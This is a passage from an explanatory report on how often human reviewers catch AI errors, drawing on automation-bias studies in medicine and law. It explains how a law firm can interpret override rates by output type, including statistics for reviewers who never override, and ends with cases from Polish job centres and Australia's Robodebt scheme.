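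The workers earned about £2 for the task and had no special training, and with only ten tables, each figure is based on very few examples. Contracts can still contain all of these traps. In the supply-contract case, 3 March was a real date taken from the wrong part of the amendment. A reviewer who knows what "effective date" means might catch that error about as easily as the annotators caught a value from the wrong cell. Deciding whether a message to a company lawyer is privileged is more like applying the emissions rules.

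The override rate can therefore change when a model starts making a different kind of mistake, even if the model's error rate and the reviewers' care stay the same. Suppose 10% of a model's values are wrong and reviewers override none of the correct ones. At these detection rates, they would override 8.2% of all values if every mistake were a mixed-up digit, and 3.1% if every mistake were a misapplied rule.

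The safety report's finding about effort comes from the half of participants who had to type in the right value whenever they rejected one. They corrected fewer wrong values than the other group, but also made fewer needless changes. Their overall accuracy was 68%, slightly above the other group's 66%, but there was no difference after adjusting for other factors. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a higher criterion for rejecting values than a loss of sensitivity. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no clear effect.

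Notes and summaries are harder to score than numbers because a draft can be partly wrong. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports on six physicians who wrote discharge notes with the help of AI drafts. An audit of 50 drafts found one invented passage, which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. A single invented passage is not enough to establish a detection rate.

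The audit also found six drafts with something missing. When the physicians wrote notes by hand for the same cases, they left out the same item 21 times out of 36, which suggests that many of the missing details weren't important. A firm that counts every omission from an AI summary as an error may likewise be counting omissions that don't matter.

Human review can remove many errors from drafted text. *For the record*, a review of software that turns clinical conversations into notes, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. However, misheard words may be easier to spot than a fluent but false sentence. The review also warns that omissions can be particularly hard to find because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

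Training people about AI may not be enough to protect them from bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which physicians with such training could choose whether to consult a language model. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, physicians whose ChatGPT advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases averaged 73.3% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. Both groups had AI, although the newsletter attributes the gap to "AI exposure". Some of the gap may come from the first group lacking good advice in three cases, and the averages don't show how many of the planted errors physicians rejected.

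The clearest evidence of missed errors in legal work comes from court filings. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 filings with invented citations, and the number is growing each year. In each case, the lawyer or self-represented litigant didn't catch the error before filing. Anyone with access to a legal database can easily check whether a case exists, so many of these filers probably never looked. But the count can't be turned into a detection rate, because nobody knows how many invented citations other filers caught before submitting.

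### Experience, time and ease of checking

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. People without the aid monitored the instruments better. People with the aid made omission errors, missing events it failed to flag, and commission errors, following its advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

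A 2023 mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues found some of the lowest detection rates. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, about 80% of grades were correct at every level of experience. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct grades fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for the most experienced.

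The radiologists' experience therefore made almost no difference except when the AI was wrong. A law firm that compared its reviewers only on documents the model had labelled correctly might likewise find them equally good and not learn who would catch a mistake.

Together with the car-price experiment by Mishra and colleagues, these studies give detection figures from about 20% to 82%.

| Type of wrong output | Reviewers | Share corrected |
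|---|---|---|
| Emissions figure with mixed-up digits | Online workers | 82% |
| Emissions figure from the wrong cell | Online workers | 77% |
| Heart-sound label, when the AI was always wrong | Physicians and final-year students | 58% |
| Mammogram grade | Very experienced radiologists | 46% |
| Verdict on a used-car price | Members of the public | 39% |
| Emissions figure that broke a counting rule | Online workers | 31% |
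| Mammogram grade | Inexperienced radiologists | 20% |

The mammogram figures count only cases in which the radiologist chose the right grade. Because the scale has several grades, a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and choose another wrong grade. The share of wrong suggestions overridden may therefore be higher than the table shows.

In all of these experiments, the AI also made errors far more often than a good model would. It was wrong in 30% of the later mammograms and in a quarter of the car listings. Given the complacency that AHRQ describes, a firm with an accurate model shouldn't assume its reviewers will reach even the middle of the range of catch rates in these experiments.

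Experience helps in some studies but not in others. In the pathology experiment, more experienced participants gave the AI's estimate less weight. In the heart-sound trial, experience made no difference. Among the Greek teachers, the extra deference to harsh AI marks appeared in those who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between subgroups are uncertain. Knowing the task well seems to protect people more than general education or familiarity with computers, which would favour document reviewers who know the contracts over those who know the software.

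Beck and colleagues asked 1,230 of their participants for their views on AI a week before the task. Those with a more favourable view accepted more wrong values. Sceptics made more unnecessary changes but were still more accurate overall. If the same is true of lawyers, staff who volunteer to test a new review tool may be the least likely to catch its mistakes.

The pathologists made half of their estimates under a ten-second countdown, which made them rely more on the AI. They abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one 19 times in each condition, but their wrong answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it. The number of cases is small, and a countdown on each image is quite different from a daily quota of 500 documents.

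Review time is also a poor guide to whether someone has found an error. The emissions annotators spent 54 seconds on screens with wrong values and 55 seconds on screens with correct ones. Slower participants did catch more errors once the researchers had adjusted for other characteristics, but they also changed more correct values. A manager who knows that a reviewer spends a minute on every document can rule out some kinds of carelessness but can't tell how many errors the reviewer catches.

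Ease of checking seems to have the largest effect. The emissions annotators' detection rate was about 50 percentage points lower for misapplied rules than for mixed-up digits, although the same people did the same job on the same kind of screen. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. AI citation checkers have a similar weakness. According to *From Process to Evidence*, they reliably found nonexistent cases, but not wrong page references or misdescribed rulings.

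A law firm can make some outputs easier to check. If the software shows an extracted date beside its source clause, the reviewer can confirm that the date appears there. This helps much less if a clause two pages later changes the date, so the designer needs to know which mistakes the model tends to make.

### Evidence that reviewers do not always defer

The best-known counterexample is *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of real decisions by call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect, and software gives them a risk score from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that a technical fault had corrupted some of the data used to calculate the scores, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score.

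Workers were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records, so they had useful information that didn't depend on the score. A lawyer would need to read the whole email, not only the model's summary, to have similarly independent information. The study doesn't provide a detection rate that a law firm could use, because many of the faulty scores were close to the correct ones and the researchers analysed past decisions instead of running an experiment.

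Clinicians also discard much of what AI writes for them. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting who sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started from a blank reply 42% of the time. When they used the draft, they kept more than a tenth of its text in only 43% of cases, or about a quarter of all messages sent. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in other live pilots, too, few clinicians used the drafts and nearly all the drafts needed editing.

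Such heavy rewriting would produce a very high override rate, but it shows only that clinicians were willing to change the text. They may have been fixing the tone or adding patient details, and could still have missed a factual error in the part they kept. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers similarly indirect evidence. In that randomised trial, physicians with a chatbot's help wrote notes that a statistical test could barely distinguish from those written without it. These physicians evidently didn't copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but they may have ignored good suggestions along with bad ones.

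The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians often dismiss correct diagnostic advice in favour of their first impression. The datasets pooled by Berger and colleagues show the same tendency in other tasks.

People are also bad at telling when AI has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than the students whose accuracy stayed the same, so the amount of influence a student reported did not indicate whether the AI had helped or hurt.

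In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) report an online fact-checking experiment in which participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own reading of the evidence. But participants also checked too little, putting in less effort when the AI was confident. Lawyers who behaved this way would override too many of the model's uncertain labels and skim the documents it labeled with confidence. Their overall override rate could look normal while they missed most of the errors among the confident labels.

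## Override rates by output type

A model can be accurate at one task and poor at another, so careful reviewers will override it often on some outputs and hardly ever on others. A single expected override rate for dates, relevance labels and summaries will therefore be wrong for most of them. Output types also differ in how much effort they take to check and in which mistakes can't show up in the override rate.

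### Seven questions about the same court file

The best evidence comes from a court task that resembles document review. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff must check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant they designed at Stanford with judges and lawyers from the Los Angeles court. For each of seven requirements, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the passages it relied on.

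The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the AI assistant, allowing up to ten minutes per case. They scored 204 case reviews in each group against the majority answer of three trained annotators. On the average requirement, students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took about 37 seconds, compared with 49 for students without it.

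The AI alone was right between 87% and 98% of the time, depending on the requirement. A reviewer who corrected every error and changed nothing else would override 13% of its answers about the last payment date and 2% of those about the sworn declaration. An earlier version of the study, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, put the lowest accuracy at 86%, which would make the range of override rates 2% to 14%.

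| Requirement | AI alone correct | Override rate of a perfect reviewer | Students with AI correct | Defects caught without AI | Defects caught with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, within the time limit | 87% | 13% | 88% | 29 of 32 | 31 of 32 |
| Debtor's address | 89% | 11% | 92% | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 92% | 8% | 93% | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Request matches the original complaint | 93% | 7% | 91% | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
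| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 94% | 6% | 95% | 11 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 96% | 4% | 98% | no defects | no defects |
| Sworn declaration | 98% | 2% | 99% | no defects | no defects |

Reviewers can override an AI as often as a perfect reviewer would and still make errors. On last payment dates, the published figures imply that the AI made about 27 errors in 204 reviews and that students using it made about 24. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the AI's mistakes overall. If they caught 15 of these 27 and changed 12 correct answers to wrong ones, they made 27 overrides, the same number as a perfect reviewer would, but still ended up with 24 wrong answers.

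Students using the AI did worse than the AI alone on the requirement that the creditor not request more than it originally claimed. They caught 17 of the 18 defects, up from 11 without the AI, but also rejected about 18 sound requests. That is about 19 mistakes, compared with 14 for the AI alone. A court that worries most about debtors overpaying might still prefer the students' results.

On debtor addresses, accuracy rose from 85% without the AI to 92% with it, almost entirely because students wrongly rejected about 9 filings instead of 25. The numbers are small, but students using the AI still missed 7 of the 19 bad addresses, and a manager who looked only at accuracy would not know that.

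The assistant saved the most time where students had to search many pages for a fact. It cut review time by 30% to 34% for payment dates, balances, addresses and declarations. The saving was 18% for the ownership record, which takes more reasoning, and 7% for proof of agreement, which is usually in one place. Neither was statistically significant. Quoted passages seem to speed up checking facts more than checking judgments.

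A log can also record decisions that nobody made. When the study's ten-minute limit ran out, the website marked every unanswered requirement as satisfied. An override log would count each of these as an acceptance if the AI had recommended "satisfied" and as an override if the AI had raised a warning.

### Relevance labels and issue tags

Overriding a relevance label means switching it between "relevant" and "not relevant". Checking a label is fairly quick. In *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (University of Florida's Journal of Technology Law & Policy, 2026), Hamilton recalls that managers of traditional reviews could expect reviewers to code a document a minute.

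In the same issue, Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave report a test of Relativity's aiR for Review on 1,600 documents, mainly emails and attachments, from a closed regulatory matter. Two lawyers who had led the original review decided which documents were relevant. Of 554 documents that the AI labelled relevant, 85 were not, an error rate of 15.3%. Of 600 that it labelled not relevant, 10 were relevant, an error rate of 1.7%. The two labels therefore need separate benchmarks. The software ran on a model from May 2024, so current models may make fewer errors of both kinds.

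The AI also labeled 368 documents "borderline", and the lawyers found only 69 of these relevant. If a firm's software treated borderline documents as relevant, a perfect reviewer would override 42% of the "relevant" labels instead of 15%.

The expected override rate also depends on how many documents in the collection are relevant. *Results Are In*, Keeling's article on Relativity's own website, describes a separate test of the same product on a collection where relevant documents were rare. Only 29% of the documents that the AI flagged as relevant were relevant, so a perfect reviewer would have overridden 71% of those labels.

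Much of this difference comes from how common relevant documents are, even when the model is equally good at telling them from irrelevant ones. Suppose a model flags 90% of relevant documents and 5% of irrelevant ones in two collections of 1,000 documents. If 400 documents in the first collection are relevant, the model flags 390, and 30 of those flags (8%) are wrong. If only 20 in the second are relevant, it flags 67, and 49 of those flags (73%) are wrong.

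The override rate misses wrong "not relevant" labels on documents that nobody opens, and there can be many such errors. In a worked example by Ahmadia and colleagues, also in the Florida journal, 4.3% of about 720,000 discarded documents are relevant, or roughly 31,000.

The AI had more difficulty with issue tags, which record what a relevant document is about. Keeling and colleagues compared its tags on ten issues with those the original reviewers had applied without AI. The AI and the reviewers disagreed about at least one tag on 380 documents, nearly a quarter of the sample. The lawyers who settled these conflicts sided entirely with the AI on 167 documents, entirely with the reviewer on 126, and partly with each on the other 87. A firm that counted every disagreement as an AI error would have been wrong about at least 167 documents.

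The AI's accuracy varied widely between tags. It wrongly applied one tag to 76 of 93 documents, a second to 36 of 100, and a third to none of 50. The tag with 76 errors was meant only for documents from 2023, but the software read each document's text and not the date stored with the file. A date filter would probably remove most of these errors, and overrides of that tag would then fall sharply even if the reviewers behaved the same way.

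The AI also left out tags. For an issue that appeared mostly in spreadsheets and charts, the original reviewers tagged 57 documents and the AI tagged only 23. A reviewer who checks only the tags shown won't find the missing ones.

The researchers stopped using the AI to tag the client's working papers after trying it on a small sample. The extracted text did not show which checklist boxes were ticked, and the software read cover pages separately from the documents they explained. A reviewer who sees the original page can correct the resulting errors, but one who sees only the extracted text may have no reason to object.

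### When competent reviewers disagree

Reviewers would override some labels even if the model were as good as a skilled lawyer, because skilled lawyers disagree with each other. *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2012) cites a study in which seven teams reviewed the same documents without AI. Any two teams agreed on between 66% and 85% of the documents.

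Agreement rates can be misleadingly high when most documents are plainly irrelevant. In another study, two professional teams reviewed the same 5,000 documents and agreed on about 70%. But Grossman and Cormack (2011) calculated in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* that the teams agreed on only 28% of the documents that at least one of them called relevant.

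The Stanford annotators' agreement rates offer a way to estimate how much ordinary disagreement between people adds to an override rate. Before the researchers took a majority vote, annotators agreed on 88% of answers about last payment dates and 100% of answers about sworn declarations. If the AI were as reliable as another annotator, a reviewer deciding independently would contradict it about 12% of the time on payment dates and almost never on declarations, so neither rate would mean that the AI was worse than a person.

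Reviewers see the AI's answer first and may be reluctant to contradict it, so the override rate could be lower than their independent judgments would produce. An override rate close to zero is therefore more suspicious on a question that divides experts than on whether a declaration has a signature. High accuracy can explain why nobody corrects the signature field, but it can't easily explain why several lawyers who would disagree with each other all agree with the model.

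Much of this disagreement comes from mistakes rather than real ambiguity. Grossman and Cormack (2012) studied a research exercise in which law students and contract lawyers coded documents, other participants challenged some of the decisions, and a senior lawyer ruled on each challenge. The senior lawyers reversed 28.8% of the "responsive" codings and 2.6% of the "non-responsive" ones. The reversal rate for "responsive" codings ranged from 2.5% on a request about fantasy football to 60.2% on one about a type of commodity deal. No AI had suggested these codings to the first reviewers.

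Grossman and Cormack then reread a sample of the reversed decisions. They judged that the senior lawyer was clearly right in nearly 90% of cases and clearly wrong in about 5%, and that only about 5% were debatable. Clearer instructions and more care could therefore prevent many needless overrides. But Grossman had been one of the senior lawyers, and when she reconsidered ten of her most doubtful rulings without seeing her earlier answers, she confirmed only five.

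### Privilege calls and extracted fields

A reviewer can override a privilege call by releasing a document the AI marked for withholding, withholding one it marked for release, changing the legal ground for withholding, or redacting a different passage. Teams should count these separately, because preventing a leak matters far more than adjusting the edge of a redaction.

To check privilege, a reviewer has to look beyond a single email to learn which people are lawyers, whether they were giving legal advice, and whether anyone outside the client's circle received a copy. Keeling and colleagues tested a tool that looked at the text of one document at a time, without its file data or attachments. A privilege model with the same limits would probably need frequent correction. Neither their study nor the Stanford one tested privilege calls, so a firm has to estimate its expected override rate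 from its own documents.

If a reviewer accepts a wrong "not privileged" label, the log shows an ordinary acceptance, and the firm may learn of the error only when the other side uses the document. In their 2011 article, Grossman and Cormack cite a case in which a court found that a company had lost its privilege partly because it handed over far too many documents. A wrong "privileged" label can also go unnoticed, since the other side can't read the document to see that the firm should have produced it.

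Extracted fields are usually easier to check. An override is a change in the value, so the software should not count rewriting "1 April" as "April 1". Blank fields cause more trouble because the override rate depends on whether they count as outputs. Suppose a model finds renewal dates in 900 of 1,000 contracts and gets 18 of them wrong. It leaves the field blank for the other 100, but 40 of those contracts do contain a date. A reviewer who corrects every error has an override rate of 5.8% if the software counts blanks as outputs, but 2% if it counts only filled fields, because that leaves out the 40 dates the reviewer added.

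### Summaries and drafts

A manager can learn very little from a simple count of overrides on summaries and drafts, because nearly everyone changes something. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports on software that listens to medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. Doctors left only 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data untouched, so the override rate would be about 85% if any edit counted as an override.

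A graded measure records how much of the text changed. The median change in these notes was 9% of the words, and a quarter of the notes had more than about 22% of their words changed. From the same notes, an organisation that counted only changes above 9% as overrides would report an override rate of about 50%, and one that set the limit at 22% would report about 25%.

The amount of editing also varied by doctor and specialty. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. The median was 8.3% in family practice but 34.4% in ear, nose and throat medicine. A law firm should expect similar differences between, say, summaries of short emails and summaries of technical reports, so it should compare reviewers only on similar work.

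Some measures count only changes to the AI's own words and miss what people add. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* covers 248 notes for which the software wrote 44,589 words. Clinicians deleted 2,274 of those words, about 5%, but added 18,140. Judged only by words retained, they appear to have accepted nearly everything, yet their additions came to about 41% of the original length. These additions may have filled gaps in the drafts or recorded things that nobody said aloud during the visit.

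The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. If a lawyer corrects the notice period in a 200-word contract summary from 30 days to 90, the edit changes half a percent of the words but could decide the case. Another lawyer might rewrite half the summary because it sounds clumsy. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians describe cutting wordy passages, replacing informal language with medical terms and making notes look professional.

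Researchers often calculate a similarity score between the whole draft and the final version. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* notes that these scores don't show what content people changed. A law firm would learn more by sorting edits into corrected facts, added facts, deleted claims and changes of style. It could then divide the number of factual corrections by the number of factual statements in the drafts, giving a rate much more comparable to the one for extracted fields.

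This sorting takes time, and so does checking the draft itself. *For the record* reports that clinicians in one simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note. To verify a summary properly, a lawyer must also read the source document, which takes up much of the time the summary was meant to save. If the lawyer skips that step, the override rate won't reflect facts missing from the summary.

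### How the mix of work changes the total

An overall override rate is an average of the rates for each output type, weighted by how many outputs of each type reviewers receive. It can therefore change when the mix of output types changes, even if the model and every reviewer perform as before.

Suppose the lawyers in the supply-contract case override 14% of issue tags and 2% of extracted dates. In March they review 500 of each and override 70 tags and 10 dates, an overall rate of 8%. In April they review 200 tags and 800 dates. At the same rates, they override 28 tags and 16 dates, and the overall rate falls to 4.4%. A manager who sees only the overall rate might order retraining, even though the lawyers' override rate for each type hasn't changed.

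The manager can check for this by applying April's rate for each type to March's mix of work. Half of 14% plus half of 2% is 8%, which matches March's overall rate, so the whole fall came from the change in mix. Differences in mix also distort comparisons between people. A lawyer who handles mostly dates will have a much lower override rate than a colleague who handles mostly tags, even if both would make the same decisions on the same outputs.

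A change in the mix of outputs can also hide a real decline in override rates. Suppose that in May tags make up 600 of the 1,000 outputs, and the lawyers' override rates halve to 7% for tags and 1% for dates. They make 42 overrides on tags and 4 on dates, for an overall rate of 4.6%. That is slightly higher than in April, even though the lawyers override each type half as often.

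## Reviewers who never override

A reviewer who has accepted every AI output for a month may have stopped reading them. But a careful reviewer can also go a month without an override if the model is accurate and few of its mistakes reach that reviewer. Before questioning anyone, a manager should work out how often careful reviewers would have no overrides by chance.

### How often zero happens by chance

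If careful reviewers override 5% of a certain type of output, each has about a 5% chance of accepting 60 in a row. In general, the chance of no overrides in n outputs is (1 − O)ⁿ, where O is the override rate expected of a careful reviewer. If that rate is 1%, the chance of no overrides in 200 outputs is 13%.

In a large team, it is common for some careful reviewers to have no overrides. If 50 careful reviewers each check 200 outputs and are expected to override 1% of them, about seven will have none. A manager who sent those seven for retraining would be choosing people at random.

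How suspicious we should be of a reviewer with no overrides also depends on how common inattentive reviewers are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reviewers accept every output without reading it. After 200 outputs each, none of those 50 will have overridden anything, but neither will about 127 of the 950 careful reviewers. Only 28% of the reviewers with no overrides are therefore failing to check. After 500 outputs each, about six careful reviewers would still have no overrides, and 89% of the reviewers with no overrides would be inattentive.

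Careful reviewers are more likely to override nothing when the model is more accurate. If the model gets 1% of labels wrong, and a careful reviewer catches 80% of those errors and changes no correct labels, the expected override rate is 0.8%. The chance that this reviewer overrides none of 200 labels is then 20%.

A manager can also use the formula to find the highest plausible override rate for a reviewer with no overrides. The usual cut-off is the rate p at which a reviewer would have only a 5% chance of making no overrides in n outputs, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so p is roughly 3 divided by n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. For a reviewer with no overrides in 300 outputs, it gives an upper limit of 1%.

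Luck is a poor explanation for a reviewer who overrides none of 300 outputs if careful colleagues override 4% of similar ones, but it could easily explain the result if they override 0.8%. The 1% upper limit applies to the reviewer's override rate, not to the share of the 300 outputs that were wrong, since someone who never looked at them would get the same limit.

These calculations assume that the reviewer made 300 separate decisions. Lawyers often review documents in families, such as an email with its attachments, and many collections are full of copies and near-copies. If the 300 documents form 60 families of five, and the reviewer in effect makes one decision per family, the real sample size is 60 and the upper limit is 5%. At an expected rate of 1%, the chance that a careful reviewer never overrides rises from 5% to 55%.

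Decisions within a family are usually related but not identical. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of documents by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the family size and ρ (rho) measures how closely decisions in the same family are correlated, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With families of five and a ρ of 0.5, the 300 documents count as 100 independent ones, which makes the upper limit 3%. A team can estimate ρ from reviewers who do override, by checking how often several of their overrides fall in the same family.

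### Comparing reviewers fairly

The expected override rate is usually based on colleagues' rates, so the colleagues need to have had similar work. The cleanest way to ensure this is for the software to assign document families at random. Suppose four reviewers each receive 500 outputs this way and make 20 overrides on average. If all four worked alike and the decisions were independent, each would usually make between 11 and 29 overrides. A reviewer who made only three is almost certainly working differently from the others, although the count doesn't show who is right.

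Many teams can't assign work at random, because German contracts have to go to people who read German and hard privilege questions go to senior lawyers. They can instead adjust for case mix by calculating how many overrides each reviewer would have made at the team's usual rate for each output type, which might be 14% for issue tags and 2% for extracted dates.

| | Tags | Dates | Overrides expected | Overrides made | Raw override rate | Made ÷ expected |
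|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 50 | 400 | 15 | 12 | 2.7% | 0.8 |
| Reviewer B | 400 | 50 | 57 | 20 | 4.4% | 0.35 |

Reviewer B is the one to ask about, having made only about a third of the expected overrides. Reviewer A has a lower raw override rate, but it is close to the rate the team would have had on the same work.

The significance of zero overrides also depends on the output type. At these rates, a careful reviewer has about a 5% chance of overriding none of 20 tags, and about the same chance of overriding none of 150 dates.

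The adjustment can only correct for differences the team has recorded. If one reviewer receives all the badly scanned letters and the team logs them as "relevance labels" like everyone else's documents, the expected number of overrides will be wrong.

A funnel plot shows each reviewer on the team as a dot, positioned by the number of outputs reviewed and the override rate. Curved lines mark how far from the team average the dots would normally fall by chance, and they get closer together as the number of outputs grows. With a team average of 4%, the 95% limits run from zero to about 9% for a reviewer with 50 outputs, and from 2.8% to 5.2% for one with 1,000. A reviewer with no overrides in 50 outputs is therefore inside the funnel, while one with 20 overrides in 1,000 is below it. Two or three careful reviewers in a team of 50 would fall outside these limits by chance, so many analysts add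 a wider pair of lines and investigate only the reviewers outside those.

Multilevel models deal with small samples by estimating each reviewer's underlying rate from both the reviewer's own record and the team's. A simple version adds a fixed number of imaginary outputs to each reviewer's record, overridden at the team's average rate. If it adds 100 outputs and the average is 4%, every reviewer starts with four overrides in 100. A reviewer with no overrides in 50 real outputs then gets an estimate of 4 in 150, or 2.7%, and one with none in 900 gets 4 in 1,000, or 0.4%. A multilevel model estimates the number of extra outputs from the data, and adds fewer if reviewers differ a lot.

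These models generally assume that reviewers' override rates vary smoothly around an average. If a team contains two groups, people who check and people who never do, the model will pull the second group's estimated rates towards the first group's and make those reviewers look more careful than they are. A model that allows for a separate group with a true override rate of zero would suit that team better.

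All of these comparisons are between one reviewer and the rest of the team, so if nobody on the team checks anything, everyone will look normal.

### Reasons for a real zero

When luck can't explain a zero, poor attention is only one of several possible reasons. Each leaves different traces.

| Possible reason | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The reviewer doesn't check | The reviewer leaves documents unopened, or accepts long ones within seconds, and misses errors planted as a test |
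| The queue is easy | Colleagues given the same documents also change almost nothing, and a fresh review finds few errors |
| The reviewer has no real authority | Zeros cluster under one manager, and reviewers describe disagreements that they didn't record |
| The form asks for reasons only when someone disagrees | Overrides appear once accepting and overriding take the same effort |
| The quota leaves no time | Overrides appear when the quota is relaxed |
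| The reviewer makes corrections elsewhere | The final documents differ from the values in the log |

Quotas and the time it takes to explain an override can together discourage reviewers from overriding. A reviewer might have to finish 480 documents in an eight-hour day, or one a minute, and spend 45 seconds typing a reason for each override. A reviewer who overrides 5% of the outputs would then spend 18 minutes explaining 24 overrides and finish 18 documents short, while a colleague who accepts everything would meet the quota. The manager could remove this difference for a week by dropping the typed reasons, or by also requiring them for a random sample of acceptances.

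Reviewers may also have an override button that they don't feel free to use. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), notes that people may hold back because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. Many may also feel unqualified to challenge a system that works with specialised data.

EDPS gives Robodebt as an example of pressure from targets. This Australian scheme issued automated debt notices to people on welfare between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review because management put volume ahead of accuracy. Retraining staff to spot errors would have done little good while the targets stayed in place.

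### Poland's job centres

The best-documented case of near-zero overrides comes from Polish job centres, which used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, about 30% of people went into the third group, for whom the centres could offer little in practice. The algorithm added up points for 24 pieces of information, such as age and interview answers. It was far simpler than a language model, but the staff's task resembled document review because they checked an automatic classification of each case and accepted or corrected it.

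*Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"; Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) uses labour ministry figures to describe the first six months. Staff accepted 99.4% of the classifications. Just over half of the staff (51.7%) never made a correction, and at 32% of the centres nobody did.

At the overall correction rate of 0.58%, someone who handled about 119 cases would have an even chance of making no corrections. If that was a typical caseload, chance alone could produce a similar share of staff with no corrections. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the figure for whole centres, because a centre that handled 1,000 cases at the same rate would have only a 0.3% chance of making no corrections. Poland had more than two million registered unemployed people in 2012 and job centres in almost 350 towns and cities, so many centres probably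 handled at least 1,000 cases.

When reviewers who never override cluster in particular workplaces, this suggests local rules or habits. EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) explain in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* that their centres belonged to local governments and did not answer directly to the ministry, so such rules could easily vary from place to place.

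Staff also had to justify each correction in the system. AlgorithmWatch reports that they lacked time to consider cases in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In *Time to Question if We Should*, Delobelle, Scott and colleagues discuss recording overrides as a way to monitor and control staff. A law firm that logs overrides to find inattentive reviewers could similarly make reviewers wary of overriding.

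The ministry took the low correction rate as evidence that the algorithm worked. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues object that the ministry used staff agreement in place of a proper test of validity, even though it acknowledged in its own documents that staff avoided corrections. Staff also seemed dissatisfied with the tool. In an official evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of job centres called it useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed.

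In a 2019 survey, Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues asked one employee at each of 190 job centres what they did when a classification seemed wrong.

| When a classification seemed wrong, the employee corrected it | Share of employees |
|---|---|
| Always | 18% |
| Usually | 40% |
| About half the time | 9% |
| Usually not | 24% |
| Never | 9% |

A third of the employees therefore usually or always let a classification stand when they thought it was wrong. Automation bias, in the sense of a failure to check, doesn't describe this well, because they had formed their own view of the case. These are the employees' own accounts from five years after the launch, and a classification that seemed wrong to them may have been right. Still, the answers give managers a reason to ask reviewers about errors they noticed but didn't record.

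Some staff seem to have changed the outcome without openly correcting the algorithm. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, and that some worked around it instead. They could do this because they chose how to record people's answers. In the 2019 survey, 82% said they reworded the questions in at least half of their interviews, and 61% said they got answers that weren't on the list of options in at least half. An employee who recorded an answer differently could get a different classification and then accept it.

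A lawyer who can edit the model's instructions could rerun a document until the label looks right, and the override log would show only one acceptance. To find such cases, the firm needs to keep the earlier outputs and record who asked for each rerun.

The ministry later tried to encourage corrections, partly by giving staff a list of standard reasons to choose from. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues think corrections probably became more common after the first months, but they give no later rate, so the effect of the list is unknown.

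*How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, reports that research on overreliance had concentrated on the limits of human thinking. It finds that policy, organisation, professional factors and technology also affected how well staff could oversee the algorithm. This gives a law firm reason to look at deadlines, supervisors and screen design before concluding that a reviewer who never overrides has a bad habit.

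### High agreement in Spain

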